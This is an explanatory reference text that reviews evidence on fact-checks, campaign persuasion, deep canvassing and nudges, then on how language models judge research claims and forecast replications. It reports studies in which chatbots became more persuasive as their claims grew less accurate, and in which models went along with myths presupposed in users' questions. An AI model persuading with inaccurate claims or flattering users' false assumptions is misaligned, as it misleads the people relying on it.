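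The effects of corrections fade, which helps explain why false beliefs survive even when corrections don't backfire. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan argues that politicians and partisan media keep repeating a false claim after the correction has worn off. Most corrections also don't reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

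The evidence on votes is mostly indirect, because researchers usually measure feelings or opinions. In the corrected analysis of the 2020 experiments, fact-checks changed feelings about the politicians and groups concerned by 0.80 points out of 100, about a thirteenth of the effect on belief. Nyhan describes an earlier experiment in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made his supporters more accurate about crime but did not make them like him any less. *Is Resistance Futile?*, a review of this literature, finds limited evidence that more accurate beliefs change preferences or behaviour.

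There are exceptions. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies in which fact-checks about abortion worsened attitudes toward the politicians who had spread the falsehoods. A well-hedged answer would describe the claim that a single fact-check changes few votes as probable, but less certain than the absence of backfire.

### Campaign contact in general elections

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign mail, phone calls and visits have an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Most earlier experiments on personal contact were too small to be very informative. The nine new ones, run with a national canvassing organisation, increased the statistical evidence on it more than tenfold.

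Their explanation is that by election day voters know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments, and few still hold views that would lead them to cross party lines if a campaign reminded them of those views. If so, effects should be larger where there is no party label, and Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. They also found effects in general elections when people were contacted months ahead and surveyed immediately afterwards, but those effects were gone by election day. Timing also matters in studies of political advertising, which find small shifts in vote choice when people answer right after watching an ad.

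Some voters may also be persuadable even if the average effect is zero. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe a group that ran early experiments to find such voters and then concentrated on them. Compared with targeting by polls and intuition, this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state and 9.3 in another.

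A model should not infer from the estimate of zero that campaigns don't matter. The experiments don't cover a candidate's positions or overall message, and other research shows that campaigns can raise turnout. There was also less evidence on television and online advertising than on personal contact. The result is about American general elections, where party loyalty is strong, and may not apply to countries where it is weaker.

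### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a longer doorstep conversation in which the canvasser asks about the voter's experiences, listens without judging and shares a personal story. It is a hard test for a model because the first famous study was fraudulent, but the method later turned out to work.

*When Contact Changes Minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) reported that a single conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser raised support for same-sex marriage for months. In 2015, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow found irregularities in the data while planning a similar study. The survey company LaCour had named had no record of the project. Green, who had relied on LaCour's data, asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did.

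Broockman and Kalla (2016) then ran a real experiment, *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, with 501 voters in Miami. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. Canvassers who were not transgender also succeeded, whereas in the fabricated study lasting change depended on a gay messenger. In eight experiments on a related idea, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found that people were not reliably more persuasive when they shared demographic characteristics with the person they were talking to (*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*).

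Larger studies found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman report three experiments with 6,869 voters on attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. The effects were d = 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of a group holding a favourable view from 50% to about 53%. In the first experiment, conversations in which canvassers and voters exchanged stories changed attitudes for at least four months, while otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no effect.

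Most of this evidence comes from one research team working with experienced advocacy groups, so results could be weaker elsewhere. It concerns prejudice and related policies, and gives little reason to expect the method to change votes for candidates. The fraud does not discredit the method, so a model's output is wrong if it states that deep canvassing "was debunked". Output that predicts large, lasting conversions is probably based on the retracted paper.

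### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without banning options or changing prices much. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, sending a reminder letter, and listing healthy dishes first on a menu. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 effect sizes from over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.43. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 67%.

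The analysis found signs of publication bias, and researchers dispute how far to correct for it. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They averaged over several statistical models of how studies get published, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. With that effect, fewer than 52% of people in the same example would do what the nudge encourages.

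Maier and colleagues found that effects still varied between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. The title of their reanalysis is easy to misread as saying that no nudge works. Simmons's objection to meta-analytic averages also applies here. Automatic pension enrolment and a redesigned menu are both nudges, but the average of their effects doesn't predict the effect of either one.

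Researchers can avoid having to choose a correction for publication bias by using trials that were not selected for publication. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two US nudge units, teams that apply behavioural research to government services. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias, made worse by small samples. The rest could reflect differences in the interventions, since the government trials relied heavily on letters and emails and rarely changed defaults.

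For the typical reminder or redesigned letter, a good answer is therefore "yes, slightly". An improvement of 1.4 points can be worth having when a letter costs almost nothing and goes to millions of people. The answer for changing a default should be a larger estimate, with the caveat that the effect depends on how easily people can opt out and how much they care.

### What persuasive chatbots reveal about facts and arguments

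Conversational AI lets researchers study persuasion by varying what the persuader says across thousands of conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with a basic instruction to persuade, telling the model to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible made it 27% more persuasive, while telling it to imitate deep canvassing made it less persuasive.

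Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The version favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly by offering relevant facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

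These results seem to contradict the findings that campaign contact had zero effect and that arguments alone failed in doorstep conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from the setting. The chatbot studies recruited willing participants and usually measured their opinions immediately afterwards, whereas the field experiments interrupted people at home and measured the result later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, about two-fifths of the effect remained. No one has shown that conversations with chatbots change many votes in a real election.

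Claims presented as facts can persuade people even when they are false. In the British experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People seem to respond to a large amount of specific, relevant-sounding information, which they can't easily check during a conversation.

False beliefs can also change, and the change sometimes lasts longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Other methods achieve less. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis that found modest reductions, with direct fact-checking and alternative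 explanations among the more effective approaches.

### Claims against which to judge a model

Each confidence figure below is the probability that a large new preregistered study in the named setting would support the claim as worded. Several claims include a threshold because a claim like "fact-checks change votes" could mislead the person asking if it were true of only a few voters.

| Claim | Best current evidence | Typical effect | Where it holds | Defensible confidence (this reference's judgement) |
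|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections usually make people believe a falsehood more strongly | Wood and Porter; Swire-Thompson and colleagues; Coppock and colleagues | The reverse: belief falls by about 10 points out of 100 | Political claims, mostly in the US, measured soon after the correction | 2% |
| On average, a correction from a political opponent strengthens the false belief | Reinero and colleagues, as reported by Nieman Lab | The reverse: belief falls, but by less than after a correction from one's own side | US partisans on social media | 5% |
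| Less than half of a fact-check's effect on belief remains after a month | *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*; Carey and colleagues | About 49% left after one week and 34% after more than two | One-off corrections without reminders | 85% |
| Reading one fact-check shifts support for a candidate by at least 2 percentage points | *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*; *Is Resistance Futile?* | Under 1 point out of 100 on feelings; little direct evidence on votes | Well-known US politicians | 10% |
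| Campaign mail, calls and visits shift vote choice by at least 1 percentage point on average | Kalla and Broockman | About zero | US general elections, close to election day | 10% |
| Deep canvassing reduces prejudice for at least three months | Broockman and Kalla (2016); Kalla and Broockman (2020) | d of 0.04 to 0.08 in the larger studies | Trained US canvassers who exchange stories with voters | 85% |
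| The average nudge has a medium-sized effect, with d of about 0.4 | Maier and colleagues, against Mertens and colleagues | d of 0.04 after correction for publication bias | All types of nudge combined | 3% |
| Reminders and redesigned letters slightly increase the desired behaviour on average | DellaVigna and Linos | 1.4 percentage points | Government services in the US | 95% |
| A chatbot told to persuade can shift political opinions within one conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | About 4 to 10 points out of 100 | Willing participants, measured straight afterwards | 97% |

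## Do models affirm research claims too readily?

The claims about backfire and nudges are famous, so a model's training data probably includes the later evidence against them. Most research claims have attracted no such attention. For those claims, a useful model would be more confident in the hypotheses that studies supported than in those they did not. In tests so far, models have distinguished poorly between the two and have usually answered "true".

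### A test on 719 business hypotheses

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, ran the most direct test. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles published since 2021 in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false. They marked an answer correct if it matched the article's result. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

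Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% in 2024 to 80% in 2025. On hypotheses the studies had not supported, accuracy was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. GPT-5 mini therefore answered "true" to about five in six of the unsupported hypotheses.

These figures also put a lower limit on the share of hypotheses that the studies supported. Call that share s. If GPT-5 mini had been right about every supported hypothesis, its overall accuracy would have been s + 0.164(1 − s). To reach 0.80, s must be at least

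(0.80 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.76

Any mistakes on supported hypotheses would mean that the studies supported an even larger share of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini scored at most four points higher than that program, and it scored lower if the studies supported more than 80% of the hypotheses.

Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for chance by assuming that a guesser would be right half the time. This gives an "effective" accuracy of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 60%. They present this figure as disappointing, but it overstates the model's performance, because always answering "true" takes no more knowledge than tossing a coin and scores much better on these hypotheses. With 76% as the baseline, the same formula gives 16% at most.

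A "true" from GPT-5 mini therefore raised the chance that the study had supported the hypothesis by at most about three percentage points. The rare "false" answers could be more informative. If the studies supported 80% of the hypotheses, for example, about 7% of the answers were "false", and a "false" raised the chance that the hypothesis was unsupported from 20% to about 50%.

Asking a question several times, which Cicek and colleagues recommend for detecting unreliable answers, would have missed most of the errors. In 2025, the model gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, and about one in six of those unanimous answers was wrong.

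The test has important limits. Both models were small and much less capable than the best available even in 2025. The answer key was the published results, so a model that rightly doubted a false positive would lose marks.

The third limit is that the model had to answer "true" or "false", so its calibration can't be measured. If the studies supported 76% of the hypotheses and a model gave each one a 76% chance, the model would be perfectly calibrated. But if it had to choose, it would answer "true" every time and be wrong about every unsupported hypothesis. The low accuracy on those hypotheses is therefore strong evidence of poor resolution, but it does not show that the model was overconfident.

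### Stronger models and null results

No one appears to have repeated this test with a leading 2026 model. The closest equivalent is *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 2,595 papers in top economics and finance journals and since updated with newer models. Each question describes a setting, a treatment and an outcome, and the model predicts whether the study reported a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect, no significant effect or mixed results.

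The 19 models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best model reached about 84% accuracy on the basic task. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy was 78% for positive effects, 64% for negative effects and 19% for null results, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

The 19% average includes some very small models, as well as tasks in which the prompt contained a deliberately falsified result from another study, so the best models may do better. Null results were also uncommon in the benchmark, so predicting an effect is a sensible guess when a model has to choose. However, Lee and colleagues looked at the confidence of one older model, GPT-4o, and found it poorly calibrated on null and mixed results. This is more direct evidence of a calibration problem than the low accuracy.

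### Claims from retracted articles

Journals retract articles for fraud, serious error, plagiarism and breaches of ethics, among other reasons. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to grade 217 prominent articles that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had raised other concerns. The model graded each article 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

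They then extracted 61 claims from the retracted articles, leaving out retractions that were only for duplicate publication or ethical violations. They asked the model ten times whether each claim was true.

| Answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 44% |
| Consistent with research | 10% |
| Partly true | 13% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11% |
| Not established, or unsupported | 22% |
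| False | 1% |

The model affirmed 12 of the 61 claims all ten times. It was more careful about some health topics. Of the five claims it questioned or rejected every time, three concerned Covid-19. Journals had retracted all but three of the 61 articles before the model's training data ended, so the answers were not simply out of date.

These results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. A retraction removes one study's support for a claim, but the claim may still be true and other studies may support it. Thelwall and colleagues also did not ask about claims from sound articles, so the test can't show whether the model was any more doubtful about claims from retracted ones. Many of the claims came from medicine and biology.

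Thelwall (2026) later asked models about the retractions directly in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*. Three open models without web access were given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and they identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They wrongly called other articles retracted in only about 0.1% of answers, so their training had left some trace of the real retractions. But even when they correctly called an article retracted, they often gave the wrong reason. A model with web access could look up an article's status.

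### Summaries that broaden the conclusions

Models can also overstate a study when its text is in the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a limit on whom it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT's summary changed this to a present-tense claim about "individuals' beliefs in climate change".

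The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also says to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model tested with that request except Claude. Across the models, it multiplied the odds by 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this. They tried only one such instruction, so the increase could also depend on its wording.

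The models also did worse than expert human writers. In summaries of 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts, who wrote for a medical digest.

The strict scoring counted any move to the present tense as a broader claim, even with a hedge such as "suggests", and did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Most of the abstracts were not from social science, and the newest models dated from early 2025. Still, many social science findings depend on who took part and where. For example, a user who reads that "deep canvassing reduces prejudice" does not learn that trained American canvassers produced the effect.

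### Psychology myths

Popular myths provide the opposite test, because the right answer is always "false". In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models about 50 myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains". With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The comparison figures for people were 51% and 63%.

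A program that always answered "false" would get a perfect score on this test, just as one that always answered "true" would do well on the business hypotheses. The myths are also famous, and debunkings are easy to find. Some are debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people. The results show that models don't agree with everything, but they don't show that models can judge an unfamiliar claim.

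*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on 20 myths and 16 facts about the brain and learning. About 26% of the models' answers on the myths were wrong, as were 6% to 17% of their answers on the facts. Teachers in earlier studies typically accepted 40% to 60% of such myths. Because the models accepted most of the facts and rejected most of the myths, a general habit of answering "true" or "false" can't explain their scores.

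The models did much worse when a question took the myth for granted. One prompt asked for teaching resources for "my visual learners", which assumes that pupils learn better when lessons match a preferred style. The models failed to challenge the myth in 51% to 66% of answers to such questions. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence reduced this only to between 36% and 64%, but telling the models to correct unsupported assumptions reduced it to between 14% and 24%. A model may therefore reject a claim when a user asks about it directly but still help the user act on it.

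*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports error rates of 44.8% for three models and 36.2% for 178 Spanish adults on statements about autism. But its item-by-item results imply an error rate of only about 24% for the adults, so it is unclear what the headline figures measure, and the result deserves little weight.

All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have run an equivalent test of psychology myths or neuromyths on the leading models of late 2026.

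### Three explanations

Models might answer "true" to unsupported hypotheses because they tend to agree with any statement, because most research findings in their training data are positive, or because they lack information about the particular study. These explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Habit of agreeing | Mostly positive literature | Ignorance of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
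| Change "X increases Y" to "X has no effect on Y" | Still "true" | Mostly "false" | No consistent lean |
| Compare studies the model can and can't recall | Errors on both | Errors on both | Errors mainly on studies it can't recall |
| Ask for a prediction without stating a claim | No lean toward positive results | Too few null results predicted | No consistent lean |

A general tendency to agree is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Models reject most psychology myths. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned toward answering "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Models also missed most of the null results in the economics benchmark, even though it contained no claim to agree with. They may still agree too readily in some situations, such as when a user states a belief.

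The predominance of positive findings in the research literature explains more of models' readiness to affirm claims than post-training does. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 models proposed hypotheses for research questions taken from recent preprints. The preprints' authors had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that post-training is not the main cause, although proposing a hypothesis is a different task from judging one.

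Lack of knowledge must also matter, because a model that could recall a study's result would not need to guess. But lack of knowledge alone should make a model unsure, and does not explain why it guesses "true". In the economics benchmark, the ability to identify a paper also had no robust link with correct answers. Most likely, a model with no usable information about a study falls back on what published studies usually report.

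That fallback is reasonable if the user wants to know what a study found, but not if the user wants to know what is true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, it estimates the gap at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%). A model that relies on the fallback could be overconfident about replication by roughly that much.

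No one appears to have run the tests in the table together on social science claims. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related experiment in medicine, where models would estimate the chance of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from their plans. In a social science version, models could estimate the probability of a positive, negative or null result in new preregistered studies. Unlike a forced choice between "true" and "false", these estimates would show whether models are overconfident as well as whether they can predict which hypotheses will hold.

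## Can models tell which findings will replicate?

When a model labels a hypothesis "true", it may only be predicting what a study reported. Someone deciding whether to rely on the finding needs to know whether it would replicate in new data. Researchers have scored forecasts of replications since 2012, first from people and later from software. People do moderately well, and the best software may now do as well. No one appears to have published a test that asks a leading 2026 chatbot for the probability that an unfamiliar social science finding will replicate.

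### How well people forecast replications

In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 means the traders collectively give the finding about a 70% chance of replicating. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled markets on 103 findings from four replication projects. The markets all ran before the outcomes were public. If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time, while the averages of the same traders' survey answers were right 66% of the time.

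The forecasters were too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets' predictions of failure were also much more reliable than their predictions of success. Of 31 findings predicted to fail, only three replicated, whereas about a third of those predicted to replicate did not.

Much of this skill may come from reading the original p-value. In the same data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that predicting success for p-values of 0.005 or less, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. The statistical model from Vu and Faridani also slightly outperformed the markets on the same 70 findings, with a Brier score of 0.216 compared with 0.220. It did better than the markets on economics experiments but worse on studies from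 *Nature* and *Science*.

Trading can make a forecast less accurate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers set the opening market prices from p-values. Those prices classified 76% of outcomes correctly, but after trading, the final prices classified only 69% correctly.

Experts seem to struggle to predict results without a p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covered 22 new hypotheses in a DARPA programme and found little evidence that researchers could do so. The test was small, and the traders had to predict the results of an unfamiliar kind of statistical analysis, so the missing p-values may not fully explain the finding.

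The SCORE project also collected human forecasts of replicability for 3,000 papers. One group, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets, while the other, repliCATS, had people discuss each claim in groups and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the outcomes of 37 high-powered replications. Each set had a median AUC of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a high AUC doesn't mean the forecasts are well calibrated.

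Median accuracy in that comparison was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science announced higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it used each method's best-performing metric.

A more recent project had weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked researchers about classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes. Survey answers had a correlation of 0.26, which is compatible with no relationship. A reasonable human benchmark is therefore about 70% accuracy and a Brier score of about 0.22, from forecasters who are too optimistic by more than ten points.

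### Early automated forecasts

Before chatbots, researchers trained conventional statistical models on past replications. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) found that useful predictors included the original sample size, the effect size, and whether the claim was about a single effect or an interaction between two variables. In a preregistered test on the 2018 replications of studies from *Nature* and *Science*, the models predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 62% for always predicting success and 86% for the prediction markets.

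Later systems used the text of the papers. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on 388 replicated studies and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicated papers in the training data. A duplicated paper can end up in both the training set and the test set, and a model can then score well by recognising it. They also found that the predictions tracked language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate.

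SCORE funded three automated systems. One was a market of trading bots, and the others drew on features of the papers, networks of linked facts and the structure of the papers' arguments. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores were modestly calibrated to the distribution of human judgements but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

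The design may explain part of the failure. Few replication outcomes were available, so the teams built the systems to predict what human experts would say. A system could look reasonable by matching the overall spread of the experts' scores without learning which papers deserved high ones. SCORE began in 2019, so the result is weak evidence about what current language models can do.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

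The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) is the largest public test of automated forecasts. Teams scored each claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. For each claim, they received details of the article, the text of the result chosen for replication and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could train their systems on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects.

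| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate in the top fifth of scores | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate in the bottom fifth of scores | 4 points below the top fifth | 33% | 29% |

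The table uses each team's best entry, chosen after the outcomes were known, so it flatters the teams a little.

Every team in round 1 did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, because they spread their scores out without the information to justify it. They did beat random scores, which would average a Brier score of about 0.33.

Predictions were much better in round 2, with median AUC rising from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The Center had released the round 1 outcomes for training beforehand. This probably helped a lot, because the earlier projects had mostly repeated laboratory experiments, whereas SCORE also tested findings from surveys and official statistics. Stronger new teams can't fully explain the improvement, since all eight returning teams did worse than the 50% baseline in round 1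 and better than it in round 2.

Calibration improved as well. The Center for Open Science sorted the scores into ten bins and compared the scores in each bin with the actual replication rate. In round 1 the rate was about 50% in every bin. In round 2 it rose with the score and came reasonably close to the expected values, except at the extremes. Claims scored below 0.3 replicated more often than predicted, and claims scored above 0.9 less often. Scores for claims that failed and claims that replicated still overlapped heavily, centring on about 0.5 and 0.6 respectively.

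In round 3 the systems separated claims nearly as well as before, but they were less well calibrated. The highest-scored claims replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, but the rate this time was 46%. Anchoring can explain little of the decline, because if every score were 9 points too high, the Brier score would rise by only 0.09 squared, or about 0.008. That could push a team from just below 0.25 to above it, but several teams scored well above 0.25.

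The change of subject may have mattered more, because the outcomes came from studies of health behaviour, while the teams had trained mainly on other fields. Chance could also explain a lot. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives half the claims a 60% chance of replicating and the rest a 40% chance. Their Brier score will average 0.24, but with only 41 claims it will exceed 0.25 about a quarter of the time. The 46% replication rate is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, so it is not clearly lower than 55%.

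Round 2 entries closed in January 2026, and SCORE published its results in April, so no system could have had access to the outcomes in advance. This makes the challenge a much cleaner test than one based on famous replications.

The competition is less informative about language models in particular, because teams could use any automated method, including language models, agents and older kinds of machine learning, and the Center has not released a breakdown of which entries used what. It promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, which does not appear to be out yet. Even entries built on a language model had training data and a structured list of statistics, which an ordinary user's question does not supply.

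The Center wants systems to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. This target is demanding, since the human markets scored 0.220 on their own set of findings. According to the preprint, the top round 2 models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. But Brian Nosek, the Center's director, told The New York Times (2026) that AI "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own".

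### Simulated participants

Researchers can have a model play a study's participants instead of asking it for a forecast. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, of which nine had replicated and five had not. The researchers gave the study questions to GPT-4o and three small open models, collected 1,000 simulated responses per setup, and ran the original statistical test on the responses. They counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the study would replicate.

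The predictions were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted successes that replicated) with recall (the share of successful replications that were predicted). The best headline score was 0.77, from the open model Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o's best was 0.67. However, predicting success for all 14 studies would have scored 0.78.

Precision is the more encouraging part of the results. In 9 of the 15 combinations of model and settings, every study that the simulation supported had also replicated with people. But the numbers of studies are very small. In one of those combinations, the simulation with Mistral supported four of twelve studies, and all four had replicated. Four studies picked at random would all have replicated about one time in seven.

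Simulated participants' answers also varied too little, and were often almost identical at low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random. This produced effect sizes as large as 21.6, whereas no effect in the Many Labs studies exceeded 2. When the answers were too uniform to calculate an effect, Saynova and colleagues counted the study as a failure to replicate. Some correct predictions of failure may therefore reflect this uniformity rather than anything the model had learned about people.

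The method does not protect against leaked outcomes. A model may reproduce the expected answer because its training data describes the experiment. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, and some of the experiments it repeated are decades old, such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's study of whether people will travel 20 minutes to save money on a purchase.

### Markets that combine people and algorithms

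Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets in which researchers traded alongside algorithmic agents. The agents, which were not language models, were trained on 402 earlier replications and placed bets based on 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. The markets covered 30 SCORE claims in six fields and took place in April 2023, years before the outcomes were public.

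When the agents traded alone, they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. Their final prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76. The average was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed, so the agents could barely tell the two apart.

Adding people to the markets spread the prices out, from 0.35 to 0.90, but didn't make them much more accurate. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or outperformed the agents in most fields. But the published prices give a Brier score of 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the agents alone, and the mixed markets made 16 correct predictions, one fewer than the agents. Markets with only people covered 15 of the claims and were right about nine, with a Brier score of 0.244. With so few claims, these differences could easily be due to chance, and all three kinds of market did about as well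 as predicting 50% for every claim.

Agents built on language models could also help by carrying out replications. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE claims, 19 of which had failed to replicate. The agents could design and run the analyses but struggled to find the new data needed for replication. If agents improve at this, a user could get new evidence about some claims instead of a forecast. This would work mainly for findings based on existing data, since an agent can't rerun a laboratory experiment online.

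### The missing test of leading models

The closest published tests of leading models without special training come from other fields. *SciPredict* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. It uses only papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and does not allow web search. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts. On the leaderboard published by Scale Labs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 25%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23% and GPT-5.2 scored 21%.

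The models and the experts differed more in calibration, which was good for the experts and bad for the models. If the same is true for social science, a chatbot could match an expert's accuracy on replications and still mislead users with its stated confidence. The models date from 2025, though, and stronger ones have replaced them.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), newer models did well at forecasting whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130, compared with 0.193 for giving every trial the average completion rate. The models were slightly too pessimistic, with average forecasts of 66% to 71% when 75% of the trials were completed.

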